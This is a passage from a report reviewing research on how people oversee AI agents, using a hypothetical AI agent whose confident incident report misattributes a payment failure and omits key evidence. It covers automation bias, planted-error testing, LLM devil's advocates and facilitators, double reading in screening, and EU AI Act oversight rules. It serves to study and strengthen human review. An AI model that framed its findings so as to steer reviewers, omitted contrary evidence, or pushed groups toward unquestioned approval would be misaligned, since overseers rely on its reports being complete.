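People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The results therefore support the paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" only in comparison with the "what if" question, and they do not show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

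A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. As printed, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumptions question as for people who were asked no question. The analysis also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, although the raw results show them doing worse, so the researchers may have reversed the coding of right and wrong answers. Unless they correct it, the experiment does not support using either question.

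Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People who answered both sets of questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one set did, so a company that chose its review form by staff ratings would have picked the longest one. However, the people who answered both sets did not catch significantly more errors.

In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud while they used both kinds of question. Several who had skipped the plan or the source documents went back to them to answer. One had been unsure how to begin checking a draft, then realised that it seemed to be written as if the AI had information that nobody had supplied. This is the active awareness that the payment reviewers would need, but people talking to a researcher are more likely than most to take a question seriously.

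Another weakness of the experiment as a model for incident reviews is that GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice answers about what the plan assumed. Participants could enter their own answers, but the list guided them. An AI system that misses an assumption in its analysis may also leave it off the list.

### Explanations that people can check

Developers can also make the AI system explain its recommendations. *AI Watchdog* notes that explanations sometimes make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and the evaluators who received GPT-4's written reasons agreed with it more often but did not make better decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For explanations to help, people also need a reason to scrutinise the output, according to a Stanford analysis cited in *AI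 Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

The form of an explanation therefore matters more than its length. Suppose the payment agent writes three pages on how expired certificates interrupt connections, which would take the network engineer longer to check than investigating the failure directly. If the report instead linked its main claim to the relevant server's traffic record, the engineer could see within a minute that the server had handled no payments.

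Hiding part of the AI's answer, so that people must work out the rest, is a less promising variation. In one experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions reduced this reliance more. A complete solution may be easier to test because the reader can follow it to the end. In another study, dividing a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit made them better at checking and steering the result. That task is close to an AI-led investigation, but the users improved at checking the analysis, which is narrower than understanding the situation behind it.

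### What direct answers do to later checking

Most of the forcing experiments lasted an hour or less, and reviewers' behavior may change over a longer period. Spatola reports that in his experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

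This finding is the most relevant to how an agent should present its conclusions. It suggests that a format can look successful for weeks while weakening the checks that people will need later. But Spatola describes the work in an opinion article, without numbers of participants, error rates or effect size, and says only that direct answers "were associated with" greater reliance. Redesigning a review process on this evidence alone would be risky.

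Other research makes the result more plausible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had received AI help gave up more easily and did worse when they later worked without it. The MIT Media Lab describes a four-week study in which a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it, but some became worse at judging unaided. Its researchers favour chatbots that ask questions over ones that give quick answers. Neither study tested people as reviewers. Someone who does worse alone might still be able to check another's work, though doing the work and checking it usually require the same knowledge.

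Letting people request AI help whenever they want can lead to overreliance and undermine learning, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article on a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess students. All the students received AI tips at moments chosen by the platform, and some could also request help on demand. Chess students have a reason to limit their requests because they want to improve, so engineers with other work waiting would probably request help at least as often.

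An agent that gives evidence or questions before its verdict would lose some of the speed that makes direct answers attractive. The payment agent could first report that open connections reached their limit as payments began to fail, and ask what had changed that day. But it would still have chosen which evidence to show. If it had found only the certificate, it would have asked about that, and the reviewers would have thought carefully about the wrong problem.

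### Accountability and instruction

Managers might instead tell reviewers that they will have to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (*International Journal of Aviation Psychology*) varied how accountable they made pilots in airline-style simulator flights, where the cockpit automation gave the pilots opportunities for omission and commission errors. Accountability had no significant effect on performance.

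Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the accountability demands but not how accountable pilots felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had done well may also have been more willing to say they felt accountable. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main result, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding to rely on.

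*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) describes more encouraging earlier research, in which accountability increased engagement and reduced bias in people working with automation. The results may differ because pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. A company's engineers may be more like the pilots than like people with nothing at stake. If so, adding their names to an approval form would change little.

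Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" evidence they had expected to see but that was not there. A reviewer who has to justify an approval afterwards could sincerely cite evidence that their check never found, so written justifications would be a poor measure of vigilance.

Instruction has had mixed results. Teaching the student flight crews about automation errors made them follow fewer wrong directives, but a short text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not help secondary-school students. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), students solved maths puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time, and they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text also led students to ignore more of the correct advice. The students seem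 to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Warnings can also come with penalties. After US investigators found that Tesla's Autopilot did not keep drivers engaged, the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 and gave them more prominent alerts. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose automatic steering. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the effect of these changes was still unclear, and that the regulator opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

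### Planting errors

A company could plant errors in an agent's reports, much as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images. It would need to tell reviewers afterwards whether they had found each error, and remove the error before anyone acted on the report.

Counting how many planted errors a reviewer catches is not enough, because someone who rejects every report will catch them all. Researchers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of sound reports that the reviewer rejects. They can combine the two in a measure of how well a person tells sound from faulty reports:

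d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors caught, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose two reviewers each read 200 reports, 20 with a planted error and 180 sound. One catches 12 errors and rejects nine sound reports, so H is 60%, F is 5% and d′ is 1.90. The other catches 16 errors and rejects 36 sound reports, so H is 80%, F is 20% and d′ is 1.68. The second reviewer catches more errors by objecting more readily, and is no better at telling flawed reports from sound ones. Twenty errors are also too few for a precise score, since someone who catches 12 of 20 could have a long-run rate from about 36% to 81%.

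People are also discouraged from objecting when real errors are rare. If one report in 100 is wrong and the first reviewer keeps the same rates, 10,000 reports will lead to 60 justified objections and 495 mistaken ones. Only 11% of the objections are right, so the reviewer has good reason to object less. If planted errors raise the share of faulty reports to one in ten, 57% of the objections are right. Planting errors could therefore keep reviewers willing to object, as well as measure how many errors they catch.

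Reviewers might learn to spot only the errors the company plants. Times and server names are easy to change in a report, and reviewers could learn to compare every time with the log. Their scores would rise while they went on missing omissions such as the afternoon's update. To detect this, the company would have to delete true findings from some reports and save certain kinds of error for later tests. It would also have to make sure reviewers who found a real error did not dismiss it as another test.

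### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues include many of these remedies in a list of proposals for people who oversee AI agents. Most of the proposals are based on research into other kinds of automation, and a few are new. Their paper reports no trial of its own.

| Proposal | Intended effect | Tested on people overseeing AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Prevents the agent's answer from shaping the reviewer's | Apparently not; tested on meal choices |
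| Choose whether and when to see the output | Preserves the ability to work unaided | Apparently not; tested on meal choices |
| Ask what an approval assumes, or what would change the reviewer's mind | Keeps people reasoning when stakes are high | Partly; Ghosh and colleagues used fixed plans and no running agent |
| Require approval before consequential actions | Gives people a chance to stop a mistake | Partly; Anthropic's test with a dangerous command had no alternative design for comparison |
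| Limit what the agent may do, review work in batches, automate routine checks | Saves attention for decisions that need judgement | Apparently not, though developers use some of these methods |
| Track review times, rejections and requests for evidence | Reveals fading attention | Apparently not as a remedy |
| Plant errors | Reveals missed mistakes | Partly; Anthropic measured detection, but not whether planting improves it |
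| Practise without AI; train people to evaluate output and notice fatigue | Maintains skill and judgement | Apparently not |
| Use breaks, rotations and shifts | Limits fatigue | Apparently not |
| Choose qualified reviewers who gain nothing from approval, and drop output targets | Removes reasons to approve by default | Apparently not |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these methods together. They argue that breaks, rotations and planted errors keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they do not depend on it. That is a good reason to try them, but a missed planted error only shows that a reviewer needs rest or more training, which a manager still has to provide. They also warn that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to improve what is measured rather than review more carefully. For example, an engineer who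 knows that the company records review times can leave a report open without reading it.

### Two remedies in the payment review

The payment company could combine judging first with the question about assumptions. Before reading the agent's report, each reviewer would spend ten minutes reading the logs, then write down a likely cause and the first thing they would check. Ten minutes may not be enough to find the cause, but each reviewer would have their own view to compare with the report.

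The report would then open, and each reviewer would have to state an assumption behind its explanation before approving the report. The certificate explanation assumes that the server carried payments, and the network engineer knows that it didn't. The exercise would take the three reviewers at least half an hour of working time in total, so the company might reserve it for reports that lead to a risky repair.

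All three could do this conscientiously and still approve the report. The database engineer writes down the connection limit, but gives up the idea after seeing that the agent searched far more logs than anyone could in ten minutes. The manager stops suspecting the afternoon's update for the same reason. The network engineer notes, in a box that nobody else reads, that the server was idle, then assumes that the other two approved because they had seen better evidence. Their notes together are enough to reject the certificate explanation, but they are on three separate forms.

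A forcing step affects one person's reasoning, and the participants in the meal and writing experiments had no colleagues to share their reasoning with. Even if the payment reviewers meet, they may spend the time discussing the certificate, just as groups in hidden-profile tasks spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

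## Trials of team roles, discussion and double review

The network engineer's note about the idle server is useless until the other two reviewers read it and take it into account. A company can try to encourage this by changing how reviewers discuss a case, who does which job, or who sees whose verdict. Researchers have tested some of these changes in trials, though mostly on tasks much simpler than checking an AI-written investigation.

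### A machine that argues back

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option so that the rest of the group has to defend it. People in this role often argue without conviction and may worry about what their colleagues think of them. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could fill the role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

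Participants in 120 online groups, nearly all of three people, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each participant made a private prediction, saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chatroom, and then voted. Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one played by GPT-3.5, in one of four versions. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and it either posted three criticisms at the start or joined in throughout.

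Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that joined in throughout and argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was small, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance 4.7% of the time if this version had no effect, just under the usual 5% limit. With four versions tested, the chance of at least one such difference in either direction by luck could be as high as 19%.

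None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The devil's advocate improved accuracy mainly for the other defendants, where RiskComp was already more accurate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the model had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how it was trained. A devil's advocate that had only the payment agent's report would be limited in the same way. It could ask whether the certificate was to blame, but it couldn't bring up an update that wasn't in the report.

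Groups with the version that seemed to work wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, but they rated their own performance lowest of all and their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). Participants rated the versions that joined in throughout as more collaborative and of higher quality than those that only posted criticisms at the start, although some participants ignored the model when it repeated itself.

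A devil's advocate might also make it easier for a junior person to object. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model in groups with unequal power. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway. These are remarks from interviews, but they are relevant to the first officer who notices an error and says nothing.

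### More facts, but not better decisions

A facilitator manages a discussion without taking a side. Two research teams tested language models in this role on hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that its members hold individually. In both experiments, the model had neither the facts nor the answer.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. One city was best when all the facts were combined, but each member's own facts favoured the same inferior city. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds.

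Groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts, out of 30, than groups with no help. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of groups with no help. The model seems to have done this by addressing quiet members by name, which it did far more often than the human facilitators. Neither the human facilitators nor the message significantly increased the number of facts shared.

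Groups with GPT-4o did not make better decisions. Of these groups, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups with no help, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 70 groups of each kind, the results are hard to reconcile with a true gain from GPT-4o of more than about seven percentage points.

Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad points it mentioned. Groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city 63% of the time. Many groups had therefore discussed enough facts to choose correctly but still chose wrongly. Their choices followed what they had heard about the inferior city much more closely than what they had heard about the best one. Similarly, the payment reviewers could discuss the idle server, the connection limit and the update, and still approve the new certificate because they had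 all started from that explanation.

The other experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Some groups had no facilitator. In others, GPT-5 messaged either the whole group or each member privately. It sent messages only when it judged that a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate argument would help.

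The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. This happened in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups with either kind of facilitator. They also reported how much more often facilitated groups voted unanimously. This table shows the numbers of unanimous groups implied by their figures.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
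|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Unanimous groups, out of 46 | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |

Here too, better decisions did not always come with more sharing. Groups whose members received private messages decided better without sharing significantly more private facts. Only messages to the whole group significantly increased sharing, and those groups decided no better than the ones with private messages.

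Most of the improvement came from groups agreeing more often. Among groups that voted unanimously, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one. Some of the extra agreement was useful. With private messages, 14 more groups were unanimous, of which 11 were right and three were wrong. But participants earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote, and a two-to-one vote for the best candidate counted as a failure. In a review, a two-to-one split gives the team a reason to go back to the logs. A facilitator that turned the split into a unanimous approval would remove that reason, and the approval would sometimes be wrong.

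The two experiments used different models, group sizes and ways of timing messages, so we cannot be certain why only one improved decisions. A likely reason is how much participants disagreed at the start. Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that pointed to a different candidate, whereas the people choosing a city all began by favouring the same wrong answer. Reviewers who have read one AI system's report are much more like the people choosing a city, so that experiment, which found no improvement, is the better guide to how much a facilitator would help them.

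### Handing over the controls

The accident records led some aviation specialists to propose that captains hand over the controls when something goes wrong. *Who Has the Airplane?* (Nutter and Anthony, 2020) describes a procedure in which the captain tells the first officer, "You have the aircraft and radios". The first officer then flies and talks to air traffic control, while the captain runs the checklists, coordinates with the crew and watches the overall situation. Many companies require or strongly recommend this procedure, according to the article.

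The captain first has to give the first officer a plan covering the route, altitude, speed and likely destination. Captains often make the mistake of leaving this out, and the first officer then keeps interrupting to ask. First officers also make mistakes. Some take the controls but don't take charge, leaving the aircraft to fly itself with no plan, and others get absorbed in tasks unrelated to flying.

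The evidence for the procedure consists of the accident records, research on crew roles, and Nutter and Anthony's experience, including one author's work as an airline captain and examiner. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned crews to hand over or not and then compared their safety. Beveridge and colleagues also left the question open in their review. Werfelman reports that they called for guidance on when and how a captain should hand over, and for training in the risks of having the captain monitor.

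The equivalent for an AI system is unclear. If the agent investigates while a manager reviews its work, the person in charge is already monitoring, as the proposal recommends. But a captain sets the plan before handing over, whereas the payment agent framed the question itself.

In a closer equivalent, a person would frame the problem and say what evidence would settle it, and the agent would then search for that evidence. The roles could also be reversed, so that the engineers investigate and the agent checks their work. An agent would not stay silent to protect its career or lose concentration after half an hour, but it could still miss the same things as the engineers, and they might ignore its objections. No trial appears to have compared these arrangements in teams of reviewers investigating a case, so the argument for them rests on theory and on experiments with individuals.

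Reviewers could also rotate roles, so that the network engineer leads one review and challenges the next, but there appears to be no trial of this among people who review an AI system's analysis. Airline pilots take turns at the controls, which keeps them in practice but has not removed the difference in accidents between captains and first officers.

A company could also assign each reviewer different evidence, so that the three don't all look at the certificate. This too appears to be untested with AI-led reviews, and it is risky because it deliberately creates a hidden profile. Córdova and colleagues' groups without a facilitator shared fewer than two of their six private facts about the best candidate. Reviewers who divide the evidence therefore need a step in which everyone sees every finding, and Alsobay and colleagues' results suggest that even this may not be enough.

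### Seeing the first reader's verdict

Trials of double review in breast screening are much larger than any experiment with engineers or students. In many European programmes, two specialists read each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and others hide it.

A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses, but also recalls more women who don't have cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings in which neither reader saw the other's decision. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, so about one in seven of the additional recalls found a cancer.

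*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared screenings in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision with screenings in which that decision was hidden. It covered 1.1 million screenings at 43 English centres. If the two readers disagreed, another reader or a group settled the case.

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
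|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls a woman after the first reader did* | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls a woman after the first reader did not* | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled in the end | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

*Estimates for women attending their first screening.

Second readers who could see that the first reader had recalled a woman agreed with the recall about five percentage points more often than those who could not, which suggests that they copied some of these decisions. Copying hides disagreement, so nobody takes a further look and more healthy women come back for tests. But second readers did not seem to copy decisions not to recall, and the share of cancers caught was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring for incident review, because approving a report is more like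 deciding not to recall a woman than like raising an alarm.

The researchers did not assign centres to hide or show the first reader's decisions, so other differences between centres could explain the results. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, so at least part of the overall difference in recalls probably has a cause other than copying.

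A Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues describe had a different result. Screening detected 83.1% of cancers when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second and 75.5% when it was visible. The programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so one reader's concern was enough for a recall. The effect of hiding the first decision therefore seems to depend on how a programme handles disagreements. If the payment company let two approvals outvote one objection, it would lose much of the benefit of keeping its reviewers independent.

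### AI in place of a second reader

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score. Only one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, while two read those with the highest scores.

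| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly left alone | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, because these include cancers that readers missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Chance could explain this difference, since the results are consistent with AI-supported screening leading to anywhere from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. The researchers had agreed in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial is good evidence that the new arrangement was not much worse by this measure, but it doesn't establish that it reduced these cancers. The increase in the share of cancers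 that screening caught was statistically significant. Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers.

Several features probably made this possible. A trained radiologist still looked at every image, and the software assigned a second radiologist to the cases most likely to need one. The radiologist could check each mark immediately against the image, without searching three logs. The question was always the same, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually showed who had been right.

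The researchers tested the features together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They said they gave radiologists the AI's information "to introduce a beneficial bias", according to a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists instead read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading, so AI can help either by guiding people or by checking their work after they have reached their own decisions.

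MASAI provides almost no evidence about shared awareness. The trial did not test what the radiologists understood, and most examinations in the AI group had only one reader, who had no colleague to share awareness with. It does show that a review can catch more problems with fewer cases read by two people. That works when each case is a single image and the possible answers are known. In the payment failure, the reviewers needed three facts from three places, and the agent had left two of them out. A risk score might have shown the company that the report should get a second reader, but it would not have pointed that reader to the afternoon's update.

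### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An online shop's investigation of its own payment failure would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

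These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

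Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face on a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate. This exception is large because the agencies that do this work are among the most likely users of such systems.

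We can test whether the rule requires independent checks by considering invented pairs of officers. In one pair, each officer compares the photographs alone and records a verdict before seeing the other's, which clearly complies. In another, the first officer compares the photographs and the second just clicks "Confirm". This breaks the rule despite the two signatures, because the second officer has confirmed the match without verifying it.

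In the remaining pair, the second officer sees the first one's verdict, then looks at the photographs and agrees. Both officers have checked, one at a time. The Act does not bar the second officer from knowing the first verdict, or require either officer to look at the photographs before seeing the system's match. "Separately" could mean "independently", or only that each officer does their own check. The difference matters because the English screening data suggest that second readers copy some of the first readers' decisions when they can see an alarm.

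The Act's introductory notes support the weaker reading. According to them, it could be enough for the system to log the separate checks automatically, and one of the two people may be its operator. Such a log would look the same whether the second officer had studied the photographs or had only clicked. The wording therefore requires two real checks but does not clearly require them to be independent, and the log cannot prove that they were real or independent. An organisation that wants independent checks will itself have to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

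### One review of the payment failure

For the payment reviewers, the most promising parts of these designs are having people frame the question, dividing the evidence, hiding verdicts and letting a single objection stop the repair. No trial has tested them together. In a hypothetical schedule, the company's software keeps the agent's finished report closed for the first 20 minutes.

| Minutes | What the reviewers do | Who can see it |
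|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Agree on the question and divide the evidence | All three |
| 5–15 | Examine one source each and write a short note | Only the writer |
| 15–20 | Read all three notes | All three, at the same moment |
| 20–30 | Read the agent's report, then record a verdict and anything it fails to explain | Only the writer |
| 30–40 | Compare verdicts and settle objections | All three, and the agent |

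The manager asks what changed before card payments began to fail at 18:04 and what evidence would rule out each possible cause. The network engineer takes the servers' traffic records, the database engineer takes the connection log, and the manager takes the list of the day's changes.

After 15 minutes, the three reviewers see each other's notes at the same time. The database engineer has written that connections reached their limit at 18:04, and the manager has written that an update went out that afternoon. The network engineer has noticed an expired certificate, but on a server that carried no payments. All three reviewers now know these facts, and none has yet read a confident explanation that omits two of the facts.

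The report opens at minute 20. Each reviewer privately compares it with the notes, without seeing whether a colleague has already approved it. The database engineer and the manager might still be impressed by how many logs the agent searched and vote to approve. But the network engineer records that the server was idle, and under the company's rule, even with two approvals, nobody may start the repair until someone has used the logs to answer that objection.

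In the last ten minutes, the reviewers ask the agent to look for evidence against both the certificate and the update. The agent can search quickly for an answer to a question that people have set, and the search protects the team against becoming too attached to its own theory. In most other cases the agent's report would be right, and this search might show that the reviewers' objection was mistaken.

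The rule about objections exists because Alsobay and colleagues' groups shared facts and still chose the wrong city. Showing the notes before the report may help for the same reason, though nobody has tested whether that order is enough. The schedule also depends on choosing the right sources. If nobody had taken the list of changes, the team could have rejected the certificate without finding the real cause.

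The review takes 40 minutes, or two hours of working time for three people. If each of them would otherwise have spent ten minutes reading the report, the review adds 90 minutes of work and half an hour's delay. Suppose that one report in 20 is wrong and, for simplicity, that a quick reading catches none of the wrong reports while the schedule catches half. The company would then do 60 extra hours of work for each additional error it caught, which would be worthwhile only for a costly error.

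The company could sort the agent's reports, as MASAI sorted its cases. It has no tested risk score for them, so it would have to sort them by how much damage a wrong repair could do. With 200 reports a year, the full schedule would take 300 extra hours if the company used it on every report, and 30 if it used it only on the 20 where a wrong repair could do the most damage. The other 180 would get the quick reading, which would miss some of the wrong reports.
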